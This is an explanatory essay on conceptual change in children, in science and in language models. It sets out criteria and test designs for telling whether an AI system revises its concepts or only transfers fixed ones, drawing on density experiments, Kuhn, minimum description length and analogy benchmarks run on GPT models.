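# How to tell whether an AI system revises its concepts or only applies fixed ones across domains

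## Concepts, frames of reference and how a language model holds them

Psychologists, science educators and historians of science use the term "conceptual change" for a change in the concepts people think with. It differs from ordinary learning, in which people add facts or correct mistakes but keep the same concepts. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. They answer questions in chemistry, law and medicine, and sometimes apply material from one field to another. This range does not by itself show that a model can revise its concepts, because it could connect any number of fields using concepts from its training text without changing any of them.

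### The basic terms

A concept is a reusable unit of thought that groups cases and supports inferences about them, such as "density" or "prime number". The developmental psychologist Carey (2000), in *Science Education as Conceptual Change*, describes concepts as units of mental representation roughly equivalent to a single word. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* gives the example of a person who knows only that wombats are animals but can still infer that they need food and oxygen. Some features of a concept matter more than others. Carey describes how a small child defines a baby as something little and helpless, while an older child thinks of a baby first as offspring and sees its smallness and helplessness as results of that.

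A representation is the form in which a system holds a concept. In a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by adjustable connections, it is a pattern of numbers. Words are a poor guide to what anyone has represented. Physics experts and novices can mean quite different things by the same term, so a correct sentence about density is weak evidence that the speaker has the physicist's concept of it.

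A frame of reference consists of the concepts, admissible answers and standards of success within which someone poses a problem. Someone who asks "Which of these two blocks is heavier?" uses a frame in which the blocks are ranked on one scale and a balance determines the answer. A balance alone isn't enough to answer the similarly worded question "Which of them is made of a heavier material?"

Cross-domain inference means drawing a conclusion about one field from structure or facts learned in another. An engineer does this when she calculates the heat escaping through a wall as if it were a current passing through a resistor. She may get a new and useful result without changing what she means by "heat" or "current".

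### How a child comes to separate weight from density

One of the best-studied cases of a concept that changes is what children mean by "heavy". Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985), in *On differentiation*, played a long series of games with 78 children between the ages of three and nine. Some of the games tested whether the children could tell weight from size. An experimenter showed the child a foam-rubber bridge with a toy alligator living underneath, handed over cubes one at a time, and asked whether each would make the bridge collapse and squash the alligator. The set included large, light cubes of Styrofoam and balsa wood and small, heavy cubes of steel and brass. The children made some mistakes, but no more on these misleading cubes than on the rest, so they were not confusing weight with size.

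The children found density harder. The experimenters first used pairs of equal-sized pieces to teach them that steel is heavier than aluminium. Then they covered ten blocks with yellow contact paper to hide the metal and asked each child to sort them into a "steel family" and an "aluminium family". The smallest steel block weighed 72 grams and the largest aluminium block 300, so a child who sorted by weight alone would put at least one of the two in the wrong family. Sixty-one per cent of the three-year-olds and the same share of the four-year-olds sorted this way. The most common pattern among children aged five to seven was to allow for size with some blocks but not others. Correct sorting became the most common pattern only at eight or nine, when half of the twelve children in the group managed it.

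Smith and colleagues attribute the mixture to a single concept with two components, heavy and heavy for its size, which the child does not yet tell apart. The two are easy to confuse because "heavy" always involves a comparison (heavy for a telephone, heavy for a child to carry), and "heavy for its size" is another such comparison. Children also judge weight by how a thing feels in the hand, and TERC's *The Child's Ideas for Grade 3, 2. Investigating Weight* points out that small dense objects feel heavier than they are, which encourages the confusion. Smith and colleagues think three- and four-year-olds have no concept of density, although about half of these younger children already showed some mixing over the whole set of density tasks.

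Mental arithmetic was probably part of the five-to-seven-year-olds' difficulty, but it is unlikely that they had the concept of density and struggled only with the arithmetic. The arithmetic seems to have mattered because children with mixed results did better on a tricky block when a similar-sized block of the other metal had come up shortly before, which made the comparison easy. But Smith and colleagues also ran a version with the metals and wood in plain view, where a child who understood density could rely on knowing that brass is a heavier kind of stuff than aluminium. The children under eight did no better on this version than on the hardest one with covered blocks.

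Learning can change a person's beliefs or the concepts those beliefs use. Suppose a six-year-old believes that a certain wooden cube is heavier than a brass one, then lifts them both and finds that she was wrong. This is belief revision, because she changes which statements she holds true while "heavier" keeps its meaning. Now suppose she has learned that steel is heavy, and someone hands her a steel ball bearing that weighs next to nothing. With only one notion of heaviness, she can treat the ball as an exception or decide that steel is not so heavy after all, but she can't keep both observations as they stand. To keep both, she needs two concepts, weight and weight per unit of volume, so that the ball can rank low on the first and high on the second. Acquiring them is conceptual change, which can involve splitting, merging, redefining or adding concepts.

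More facts would not have helped her, because she would have interpreted each one using her old concept. Smith and colleagues observed children doing this. They showed them that a small piece of steel balanced a large piece of aluminium, which to an adult means that steel is the denser metal. Some of the younger children concluded that steel and aluminium are equally heavy. Others called steel the heavier stuff but then predicted that two pieces of the same size would weigh the same, "because they weighed the same before". The experimenters next put two equal-sized pieces on the balance, let the children see the steel side go down, and left the balance that way as a reminder while the children tried to find a piece of one metal that would match the weight of a piece of the other. Although all the children had the same facts in front of them, only about four in ten of the five-to-seven-year-olds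 got these problems right throughout, against 83 per cent of the eight- and nine-year-olds.

The old concept also comes with other early ideas about weight and material. In a smaller set of interviews, three quarters of the four-to-six-year-olds insisted that a Styrofoam ball weighs nothing, and many children of five to seven thought that clay stops being heavier than playdough once the pieces are small enough. For them, weight is something one feels. At eight or nine, most said that the ball weighs a tiny bit, because everything has to weigh something. Over the same years, children stop thinking of wood or steel as what large objects are built from and start thinking of it as what an object consists of at every point. Density can be a property of materials only when they are understood in this later way, so the child has to change several concepts more or less together.

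Carey's *Cognitive Science and Science Education* (1986) describes a paradox in science teaching: people understand new things by fitting them into ideas they already have, but science teaching aims to replace those ideas. diSessa, in *A History of Conceptual Change Research*, lists matter and density among the topics where conventional teaching usually fails. According to Carey, working on the concepts does help. A teacher asks the class for the weight of a pile of rice, then of one grain, half a grain, and half of that. Most pupils agree that at some point the rice weighs zero grams. The teacher then asks how a pile weighing two grams can consist of pieces that weigh nothing. The pupils have been told nothing new about rice, but they can no longer be comfortable with weight as something one feels. In another exercise, they compare boxes by the total number of dots and by the number of dots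 per box, then apply the same distinction to weight and density. This is a cross-domain inference, or close to one, and here it helps to change a concept. Drawing such inferences and revising concepts are separate abilities, but the first may well help with the second.

Observation still plays a part. Smith and colleagues suggest that a child may first feel the need to distinguish weight from density on noticing that steel objects are always heavy for their size but not always heavy. The border between the two kinds of learning is also not sharp. Carey herself says that many differences between concepts are matters of degree, and some researchers doubt that children have a theory orderly enough to overthrow. They describe a loose collection of small intuitions that the child gradually organizes.

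### The same thing in science, and Kuhn's paradigms

Scientists have changed concepts in several ways. Galileo split a general notion of speed into average and instantaneous velocity, and he merged Aristotle's "natural" and "violent" motion into one concept of motion. Newton redefined weight as a relation between objects, when it had been thought of as a property of a single object. *Concept and Feature Change in Scientific and Deep Neural Net Representations* (Votsis, 2025) adds the example of the planets, which in ancient times included the Sun and the Moon but not the Earth. Votsis also counts as new concepts those that scientists introduce to explain a correlation by an unseen common cause, as biologists did with common ancestors.

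The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn made such episodes famous in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Most research, he argued, is "normal science", in which scientists solve puzzles inside a paradigm, a body of theory, method and exemplary results that defines what counts as a problem and as a solution. Results that don't fit accumulate, and scientists eventually explain most of them with more work. Occasionally they can't, a rival paradigm appears, and the field adopts it. For example, eighteenth-century chemists reasonably classed a mixture of water and alcohol as a compound. After John Dalton's atomic theory, which allowed atoms to combine only in whole-number ratios, chemists no longer counted a mixture that forms in any proportion as a compound. They classed the same liquid differently because they had changed what "compound" meant and which experiments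 were relevant. In the terms used here, normal science goes on within a frame of reference, and a change of paradigm replaces the frame.

### Where a language model holds its concepts

Where concepts are held matters much more for a language model than for a child, because a model's concepts could change in four places, and how long a change lasts depends on where it occurs.

The most permanent place a language model can hold a concept is its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in the network. Votsis describes how training produces them. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by the weights on its incoming connections, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer. The last layer outputs a prediction. An algorithm measures how far the prediction is from the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to bring it closer,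 and the process repeats a vast number of times. Votsis cites one estimate that recent GPT models have hundreds of billions of weights. Developers may adjust the weights later through further training (fine-tuning) or replace them with a new version of the model, but they normally stay fixed while people are using the model.

No one enters a definition of density in this process. Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, stresses that language models hold concepts implicitly, spread over many numbers, and that researchers have to find them after training. They may fit a simple classifier, called a probe, to the network's internal values, or use a second network to break those values down into features a person can interpret. However, when researchers retrain the second network from a different random starting point, only some of the features reappear, and a probe can pick out something that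 merely correlates with a concept. A representation is *inert* if researchers can read it out of a model but it plays no causal part in the model's answer to the task at hand, and *deployable* if it does play such a part. Finding a pattern for "density" inside a model therefore does not by itself show that the model uses it.

The second place a language model holds concepts is in its activations, the internal values that a probe reads. They are the closest thing the model has to a thought at a particular moment, and they are just as brief, because the network computes them afresh for each input. The weights are the same for every user, but the activations depend on the text. For example, the word "heavy" produces different activations in a sentence about rain than in a sentence about lead.

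The third place is the context window, the text the model can take in at one time. It contains the user's request, any instructions and documents that came with it, and whatever the model has written so far. Models can pick up a task or a new word from explanations and examples in the context window without any change to their weights, an ability researchers call in-context learning. The fourth place is external memory, which consists of notes, files or databases outside the model. The harness, the software that runs the model and manages its prompts and tools, can save a note after one session and put it back into the context window at the start of the next.

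Suppose a user tells a model that "heavy" now means heavy for its size. The instruction enters the context window but doesn't change the weights. If it has any effect, it changes the activations for "heavy", and the model will call a ball bearing heavy and a large log light. The new meaning is lost when the session ends, unless the harness has saved it in a file, or the developer later trains on the conversation and some trace of it gets into the weights.

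Saving a definition doesn't necessarily change a concept. A pupil can carry a card with "density is weight per unit volume" written on it and still sort the blocks as badly as before, so we should judge whether his concept has changed by how he sorts them.

### Two independent properties

Whether a system infers across domains is a separate question from whether it revises its concepts, and each of the four combinations of answers has at least a plausible example.

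| | Keeps its concepts | Revises its concepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Stays within one domain** | Rule-based expert system | Game-playing network during training |
| **Infers across domains** | Deployed language model (disputed) | Working scientist |

A rule-based expert system, such as the medical programs of the 1970s, applies rules that people wrote by hand. It may diagnose infections very well, but it cannot assess bridges, and its categories stay the same unless a programmer changes them. A network that learns a board game by playing against itself can play only that game, but its training changes the patterns it uses to judge positions. Some patterns that worked against weak play may disappear as the network improves. Calling these patterns concepts stretches the word a little, but the example shows that a system can make this kind of revision within a single domain.

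Newton is an example of the scientist. He explained the fall of bodies on Earth and the motion of the Moon with one law, which is among the largest cross-domain inferences anyone has made, and he changed the concept of weight in the process. Most working scientists do something much smaller, and many spend a whole career in normal science without changing a central concept. They still belong in the same cell as Newton because they are able to change one.

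The language model's row in the table is easier to accept than its column, which is disputed, though how far its knowledge carries from one field to another needs testing. Some would leave it in the left column, with systems whose concepts are fixed, because its weights do not change while people use it. Others would move it to the right column, with systems that revise their concepts, because a paragraph in the prompt can be enough to change how it uses a word.

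## Setting criteria for a genuine change of concept

The two sides in the dispute over whether language models revise their concepts often agree about what a model does. More observations will not settle the dispute until both sides also agree on what would count as a change of concept.

### When a new concept pays for itself

In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) propose a criterion for primitives, the basic units of vocabulary from which a system builds its solutions, that is precise enough to calculate with. A programmer who keeps writing the same ten lines of code can put them in a function and then write only its name. The function takes some space to define, but every later program that uses it is shorter. Cao and Yang think of concepts in much the same way. One of their examples is "number", which is useful because it applies to apples, chairs and people.

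The idea comes from minimum description length, the principle that the best theory of some data is the one that minimizes the total number of bits needed to write down both the theory and whatever it leaves unexplained.

In Cao and Yang's terms, a new primitive is *generative* for a family of tasks if it satisfies two conditions. Amortized compression requires that the cost of defining the primitive, plus the total length of the solutions written with it, come to less than the total length of the solutions without it. In symbols,

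L(π) + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f),

where π is the primitive, f runs over the tasks in the family, and L and L′ are lengths in the old and new vocabularies. Feasibility extension requires that the primitive bring within reach some tasks that the system could not solve before on the same search budget, meaning the same allowance of attempts or computing time. Each solution's length is that of the shortest one the system can find on its budget. If it finds none, the length counts as infinite.

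Suppose a family has ten tasks, each with a 40-bit solution, for a total of 400 bits. Adding a primitive that takes 60 bits to define and shortens each solution to 25 bits reduces the total to 60 + 250 = 310 bits. With only three tasks, the primitive would raise the total from 120 bits to 60 + 75 = 135. Each use saves 15 bits, so four tasks offset the 60-bit definition, and the primitive reduces the total only when there are five or more. The condition therefore excludes a concept that helps only with the case at hand.

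Shorter solutions are also easier to find, because there are about a trillion strings of 40 bits but only about 34 million of 25 bits. Suppose a system searches blindly, shortest strings first, and can make at most 35 trillion attempts. It will find all ten of the 40-bit solutions, but not the solution to an eleventh task that needs 55 bits, because there are about 36,000 trillion strings of that length. If the primitive saves 15 bits here too, the solution shrinks to 40 bits and the system can find it, a gain called feasibility extension.

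The eleventh task also exposes a fault in the definition. Its length counts as infinite before the system has the primitive, so the old total is infinite and any finite new total is less. A primitive that took a million bits to define and saved none on the other ten tasks would pass. Every generative primitive must make at least one such task solvable, so amortized compression never compares the bits needed to define a primitive with the bits it saves. It requires only that the system can solve every task in the family once it has the primitive, because a single unsolved task would leave both totals infinite and neither less than the other. That requirement has nothing to do with compression, and few families of hard problems would satisfy it.

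The simplest repair is to add up the lengths only over tasks that the system can solve both before and after the change, and to check feasibility separately. The comparison is then 310 against 400 again, the eleventh task counts only towards feasibility, and the million-bit primitive fails. A larger vocabulary also gives the system more combinations to try, so it may no longer be able to solve some tasks. The repaired sum omits these tasks, so a tester should list them. The repair also penalizes a concept that makes a new class of problems solvable but saves no length on the old ones. A tester who wants to admit such concepts can give unsolved tasks a large finite length instead of an infinite one, though the result then depends on the length she picks.

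Even after the repair, whether a primitive is generative depends on the family of tasks and on how many attempts the system is allowed. With enough attempts, the system would have found the 55-bit solution without any new concept.

*Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry* (Amornbunchornvej, 2025) describes a similar trade-off geometrically. Each experience is a point, and the system's concepts are the directions in which it can describe that point. Anything those directions can't express is error. Suppose a system has only the horizontal direction and meets the points (3, 4) and (1, 2). It misses the vertical parts, 4 and 2, so adding a vertical direction would remove a squared error of 16 + 4 = 20. Each new direction also carries a fixed penalty for complexity, so the system should add this one only if the penalty is below 20. It should never add a direction that removes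 no error.

This rule prevents needless new concepts, but a system can satisfy it by repeatedly imagining a single experience. Suppose the penalty is 10 and one experience leaves an error of 4, which is too little to justify a new direction. If the system imagines the same experience twice more, the error adds up to 12 and the direction becomes worth adding. Amornbunchornvej counts this as one way imagination contributes to learning. It would also let a system adopt a concept because of one strange observation, so a tester should measure how much the concept reduces error on fresh cases.

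### Four levels, the highest of them empty

Both calculations assume that someone can measure what a concept saves, but often nobody can. Cao and Yang describe a "verifier gap", where a verifier is whatever determines that a candidate answer is good, such as a proof checker, a unit test or a human judge. The gap takes two forms. Sometimes the standard is clear but slow to apply, as when a drug needs years of trials. In harder cases, the problems that would justify a concept can't be stated until people have the concept. Cao and Yang give the examples of entropy and the gene, whose value was shown by later theories and experiments. Amornbunchornvej's rule would reject any concept of this kind that removed no error on the experiences collected so far.

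Cao and Yang use the two gaps, in vocabulary and in verification, to sort AI systems into four levels.

| Level | What the system can change by itself | Example systems |
|---|---|---|
| **L0** | Nothing; it answers from a fixed vocabulary, with no loop for improving its answers | Chatbots, including those that look up documents, reason step by step or use simple tools |
| **L1** | Its candidate answers, by repeated trial against a fixed verifier | FunSearch, AlphaEvolve, coding agents with unit tests, theorem provers with proof checkers |
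| **L2** | Part of its vocabulary or research plan, within a domain and under a verifier that people supply | DreamCoder, Stitch, "AI co-scientist" systems, autonomous laboratory agents |
| **L3** | Its vocabulary and its verifier | None |

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use a language model to propose programs and an automatic evaluator to score them. DreamCoder and Stitch turn recurring pieces of code into reusable functions, so they are the clearest cases of a growing vocabulary, though only inside formal languages. Cao and Yang write of L3 that "the top rung is empty". They add that larger models, longer contexts and more elaborate harnesses do not necessarily bring a system closer to L3. They also cite Tom Zahavy, who argues that language models struggle with leaps like the one from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity.

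This position still needs testing, because Cao and Yang classify systems by their design and do not measure any of them against the definition of a generative primitive. They place chatbots at L0 because they consider the chatbots' vocabulary fixed, but whether it is fixed is the point in dispute. They acknowledge that their framework is mainly diagnostic and needs controlled experiments.

L3 also combines several abilities. A system must notice that its concepts are inadequate, invent a better one, store it, reuse it in other fields and revise its own standards of success. A system that did everything except revise its standards would be rated L2, the same as a program that only builds up a library of functions. Many human scientists would struggle to reach L3 individually, and Cao and Yang credit whole communities of researchers with partly closing the verifier gap. Testing the abilities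 one at a time is therefore more informative. But some philosophers have argued that nobody can learn a radically new concept, and logicians have debated whether conceptual change differs from a change of belief.

### Whether anyone can learn a radically new concept

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued from 1975 onwards that learning a concept means forming a hypothesis about its meaning and finding that the evidence confirms it. The learner has to express that hypothesis in concepts she already has. If those are enough to define the new concept, it is not radically new. If they aren't, she cannot form the hypothesis, so she cannot learn the concept. Fodor thought that hardly any everyday concepts can be defined in simpler terms, and he notoriously concluded that people do not learn even the concept of a doorknob.

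*The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) points out that Fodor thought people could acquire concepts that were neither innate nor learned, because he reserved "learning" for cases in which the evidence confirms what the concept means. Someone judging an AI system can leave open whether the process counts as learning, provided the system has the new concept and uses it.

Clatterbuck and Gentry reply to Fodor more directly in *Learning incommensurate concepts*. They picture a space whose axes are features, such as height and weight. Some concepts are regions of this space, such as giraffes at the tall, heavy end, and others are the axes themselves. A learner who can only mark out new regions is limited to the features she started with. Changing the axes also changes which things count as similar, and so which groupings she will find natural later.

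The examples come from simple machine-learning methods. In one, a program has to use a straight line to separate a cluster of As from a ring of Bs around it, which is impossible on the original axes. If the program replaces the vertical axis with a new feature, z = x² + y², the squared distance from the centre, the As all have low values and the Bs all have high ones, so a straight line can separate them. A similar method works when each of two groups occupies a pair of opposite corners of a square. The program adds a third axis, the product of the other two, which raises one pair of corners and lowers the other, so a flat plane can pass between them.

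In another example, a program receives the heights and weights of people and giraffes. The two measurements rise together, so the program finds the line along which the data vary most and replaces both with a single feature, which Clatterbuck and Gentry call "bulk". Nobody gave it bulk as a hypothesis to test. This bears on the philosopher Georges Rey's objection that learning by analogy is circular, because one must already represent what two domains have in common to see that they are alike. The program extracts the common factor without having represented it beforehand.

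A defender of Fodor can answer that z is a formula in x and y, and bulk is a weighted sum of height and weight, so neither is radically new. The program could also find only the kinds of axis its designers allowed for. Clatterbuck and Gentry concede that, mathematically, there may be no difference between changing the axes and drawing a more complicated boundary in the old space, but they think what matters is the effect on later learning. A learner who begins with bulk as her only axis can't necessarily work back to height and weight, and she will draw different generalizations from the next few examples.

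This seems a better standard than Fodor's, which is definability. By his standard, the concept of density is not radically new to anyone who understands weight, volume and division, yet pupils who understand all three still find it hard to learn.

Strößner (2021), in *Conceptual Learning and Local Incommensurability*, calls two conceptual systems incommensurable if one can tell apart two possible objects that the other cannot. A definition never creates such a gap between systems. Defining "bachelor" as "unmarried adult man", for example, adds no distinction that people could not already draw. When people learn from an example, they take a puzzling object as a model and group with it whatever is similar enough, which can create a gap. The new system can still express everything the old one could, so the gap runs in only one direction. A definition can still make a later change possible, because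 once "bachelor" is a word in its own right, people can decide that it excludes Catholic priests. The old definition then no longer gives its meaning.

An abbreviation can count as a new concept under Cao and Yang's criterion, but for Strößner it adds no expressive power. These results are compatible because an abbreviation can change what a system finds in the time it has without changing what it could express given unlimited time.

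### Whether conceptual change is belief revision on a larger scale

Belief revision theory is a branch of logic that studies how a rational agent should change a set of statements when new information conflicts with it. In 1992 the philosopher Paul Thagard argued that this theory cannot account for the more radical changes in science. He described a conceptual system as a network whose links record, for example, that a canary is a kind of bird, a beak is part of a bird, canaries are yellow, and Tweety is a canary. He then ranked nine degrees of change. The mildest is adding an instance ("that blob in the distance is a whale"), followed by adding a rule ("whales eat sardines"). In more radical changes, scientists add parts, kinds and new concepts, abandon a distinction, or move a branch of the network, as astronomers did when they began to count the Earth as a planet. The most radical is "tree-switching",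 in which scientists replace the principle behind the whole classification, as Darwin did when he classified living things by descent instead of by form.

Thagard thought that belief revision could handle only new instances and new rules, because the other changes rearrange many links at once. Bozdag and De Benedetto (2022), in *Taking Up Thagard's Challenge*, answer him with a logic that revises pieces of a conceptual network instead of individual statements. To reclassify orcas as mammals, for example, it can remove the link from orcas to fish, add one from orcas to mammals, add any links that follow, and keep the consistent parts of the result. They model every degree of change on Thagard's list except tree-switching, in which the links may stay the same while the meaning of "is a kind of" changes.

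Bozdag and De Benedetto's reply succeeds partly by granting Thagard's point, since they conclude that a satisfactory account has to work with concepts directly. They show that conceptual change can be orderly and follow rules much like those for beliefs, a useful result because Kuhn's readers sometimes take such change to be irrational. But they don't explain how new concepts are invented, because they assume a constant stock of concepts for simplicity, and a "new" concept is one that the system takes from this stock.

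It can be hard to tell whether a concept or only a belief has changed, and Strößner gives an example of each. Aristotle knew that whales have a blowhole instead of gills and bear live young, yet he repeatedly called them fish. Linnaeus, the eighteenth-century founder of modern classification, also put them under fish at first and moved them to the mammals only in the tenth edition of his system. The relevant facts had been available for about two thousand years before naturalists changed how they grouped animals. Aristotle also claimed that all animals with hair bear live young. The egg-laying platypus showed that this claim was false but didn't change its meaning. Strößner therefore treats its discovery as leading to a change of belief, even though it greatly influenced the study of mammals. The size of the surprise is thus a poor guide to which kind of change occurred. A tester should ask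 whether the system now rejects an old statement or means something different by it.

### Whether fixed weights mean fixed concepts

A third objection applies only to machines. Some critics argue that a language model's concepts must be fixed because its weights are. Cao and Yang come close to this argument when they list fixed weights among the things that hold current models within a frame. The argument has some force because the weights determine in advance how the model will process every possible prompt. In a sense, then, any concept it seems to acquire was already there.

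But an ordinary computer's circuits also stay the same whether it runs a chess program or a spreadsheet, and it can run programs its makers never thought of. A model's weights might work like those circuits, as a fixed interpreter that runs the prompt as its program.

Two mathematical results support the comparison. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that there is a single finite Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that can compute any computable function given the right prompt. The proof does not establish whether any existing model can do this. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) proves that a model Google had already released, gemini-1.5-pro-001, can simulate any algorithm without changes to its weights when its output is fed back as further input.

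These results apply too widely to settle the question. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) extends them to small, untrained networks with random weights, which nobody would credit with the concept of density. To make such a network compute anything, someone has to construct a codebook that translates the problem into symbols that produce the right responses. A trained model is much easier to program because it responds to ordinary language, but the user still has to search for a prompt that produces the right behaviour.

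Claims that a system only applies old concepts, or that it can revise them, mean little without a limit on search. If a concept counts as old whenever the weights make it possible, then a child had the concept of density from birth, because her brain was always capable of acquiring it. If a system counts as able to revise its concepts whenever some prompt would make it behave accordingly, then a random network can revise its concepts. The criterion should therefore consider how much search it takes to reach the concept and who does the searching. A model that arrives at density after weighing forty blocks has done the work itself, whereas if a user writes a page explaining density, the user has done most of it.

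Both sides also have to say whether they are describing the weights, the activations, or the model together with any notes its harness saves. The critics are right that the weights stay fixed during use. But there is some evidence that the activations reorganize around meanings given in the prompt, so a concept may change for as long as the conversation lasts.

### Five questions to put to a system

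The abilities that L3 combines and these disputes suggest five questions, and a system can pass on one and fail on another. For each answer, testers should report the level they examined and the budget, including the number of attempts and the amount of human help.

*Transfer* means applying knowledge from one domain to another when nothing in the training data connected the two. A system shows transfer if it solves a problem in one field using structure it learned in another, still does so when the tester changes the wording, and loses its advantage on similar problems where that structure doesn't help. It doesn't show transfer if it succeeds only with familiar pairings, or only when the prompt points to the other field. False positives usually come from contamination. For example, a model that treats heat flow as an electric current may have learned the comparison from engineering textbooks.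 Even a well-supported finding of transfer establishes only that the system can make inferences across domains, not that it has changed a concept.

For *revision on request*, the tester assigns a word a meaning that conflicts with the system's training and checks whether the system's inferences follow from it. Suppose "heavy" now means heavy for its size. A system that has adopted this meaning will work out, without being told, that half a log is exactly as heavy as the whole log. A system that slips back into the ordinary meaning during a longer problem, or copes only with the examples in the prompt, has not adopted it. The usual false positive is relabelling, since the model already has the concept of density and may only have swapped one word for another. A tester can make relabelling harder by choosing a meaning for which there is no word. Clatterbuck and Gentry mention "burse", which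 the philosopher Jacob Beck made up to describe anything that is green and circular, or blue with a prime number of sides, or red and shown after a yellow triangle.

A test of *revision on evidence* gives the system cases that its concepts cannot accommodate, like the steel ball bearing that weighs next to nothing, without telling it that a concept has failed. To pass, the system has to split or redefine the concept unprompted and then predict new cases correctly. It has kept its old concept if it lists the awkward cases as exceptions, or if it only gives up a false generalization, as zoologists did over the platypus. False positives usually come from the prompt. A request to "explain the anomaly" reveals that there is one, and if the anomaly is famous, the system may already know the explanation.

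A conceptual change meets the *persistence* criterion if the system still uses the changed concept in a later session, on new tasks and without a reminder from the user. A change that disappears with the context window does not persist. If the harness keeps the concept in a file and the system applies it correctly, the change persists in the model and its memory together, but not in the model alone. The most common mistake is to count the file itself as evidence of persistence, because a system can retrieve a definition and then ignore it. Cao and Yang propose a useful check, which is to remove the stored concept and see whether performance suffers.

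*Invention with selection* requires a system to come up with a concept that nobody supplied and to judge that it is worth keeping. To qualify, the concept must be absent from both the training data and the prompt, the system must pick it out from its own failed ideas, and it must meet the repaired version of Cao and Yang's criterion on tasks that nobody chose with that concept in mind. A system that produces hundreds of candidates and leaves people to find the good one does not qualify, because people did the selecting. Most false positives arise this way, because readers see the candidate that someone liked and not the ones that person threw away.

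The way a program stores its ideas can also mislead people. In the 1970s Douglas Lenat built the Automated Mathematician, which made small changes to short Lisp programs and seemed to discover one mathematical concept after another. He and John Seely Brown later concluded that much of this success came from the encoding, because random changes to a Lisp program often yielded a meaningful mathematical object. A tester can check for this by making random changes in the same encoding and counting how many results look like discoveries.

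## Testing whether a system carries knowledge from one domain to another

The question about transfer has the longest experimental record of the five. Psychologists used analogies to test whether people transfer knowledge decades before language models existed, and testers can use their theory of analogy to determine which similarities matter.

### Analogy as structure mapping

In 1983 the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed that people understand an analogy by matching the relations in two situations, largely ignoring the properties of the individual objects. She called this structure mapping. When a teacher compares an atom to the solar system, the electron corresponds to a planet because each goes around something that attracts it. Students don't infer that the nucleus is hot and yellow like the sun. Gentner also proposed that people prefer a mapping that carries over a connected set of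 relations, such as a chain of causes, to one with several unrelated matches.

Gentner and her colleagues later wrote sets of short stories to test people on this. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) reproduces one set. In it, a mule named Julius sees some pears on a window sill, suspects they are rotten, and wants to get some to check. They are too high for him, and he is disappointed. The reader has to decide which of two stories about a girl named Cindy is the better analogy.

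| | Julius | Cindy, story A | Cindy, story B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wants** | Pears | Records | Records |
| **Reason** | To check his suspicion that they are rotten | To check her suspicion that they are bad | None given |
| **Obstacle** | Too high | Too expensive | Too expensive |
| **Outcome** | Disappointment | Disappointment | Disappointment, then a decision that they are probably boring |

The answer is story A, because every causal link in Julius's story still holds if we replace Julius with Cindy, the pears with the records, and height with price. The suspicion leads to the wish, the obstacle blocks the wish, and disappointment follows. In story B, Cindy forms her low opinion of the records last, to console herself for not being able to buy them. Both stories contain the same girl, shop, price, disappointment and low opinion, so someone who only counted shared elements could not choose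 between them.

A mapping becomes a cross-domain inference when one side is incomplete. Someone who had read only as far as the price of the records could predict Cindy's disappointment from the mule's. An engineer does the same when she treats heat escaping through a wall as an electric current. The temperature difference corresponds to the voltage and the wall to the resistor, so the formula for the current also gives her the heat loss.

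### Designing a fair test

Before the system answers anything, a tester chooses two domains and writes down the relation they share. Otherwise the tester can easily find some relation that fits whatever the system answers.

The tester then has to make sure that nothing in the training data already connects the two domains. She usually can't check this directly, because most companies don't publish their training data. She could train a model only on texts from before a discovery, but it is much cheaper to build the problem from invented items, such as an alphabet in a new order or a city known only by a number. The system may then fail simply because it mixes up the order of the new alphabet, so she also needs to check separately that it can handle each domain alone.

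Next she rewords the problems, renames the things in them and reorders the answers. She also adds problems that look similar but where the shared relation doesn't help. Finally, she gives the same problems to people and works out how well the crudest shortcut would do.

GPT-4's results on Gentner's stories show why order and wording matter. GPT-4 chose the correct story in 16 of the 18 problems when it came first, but in only 11 when it came second. Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that the correct story often matches the source almost sentence by sentence, while the wrong one does not. A program could use that resemblance to pick the right answer without representing any causes. Lewis and Mitchell therefore rewrote the correct stories to remove the resemblance and tested people and GPT-4 again. The order of the answers affected GPT-4 but not the people, and the rewriting may also have affected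 GPT-4 more than it affected them.

### The dispute over letter strings

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised letter-string puzzles in the 1980s as a test of analogy that requires almost no knowledge of the world. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, because they see the change as replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Another possible answer is i j k e, which follows the rule "replace the last letter with e".

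In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, scored above the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of these puzzles without training on the task. They concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model.

The alphabet is among the most common sequences in training text, and GPT-3 may also have seen letter puzzles based on it, so Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, shuffled the letters. Their alphabet began x y l k w b f z t n, and they printed it in full before each problem. A puzzle might change x y l k to x y l w, replacing the last letter with the next one in the shuffled alphabet. By the same rule, b f z t should become b f z n. A solver who uses the ordinary alphabet by mistake will answer b f z u. GPT-3 did worse with the shuffled letters.

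Lewis and Mitchell extended the test to 263 people and three GPT models. They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. Across all alphabets, people solved 75 per cent of the simplest problems, and the models solved between 35 and 49 per cent. People did about as well with an altered alphabet as with the ordinary one, whereas the models got worse, especially with symbols. The contrast was weaker on harder problems because people struggled too. With one added complication, such as a target string in reverse order, people solved 36 per cent and GPT-4 solved 27 per cent.

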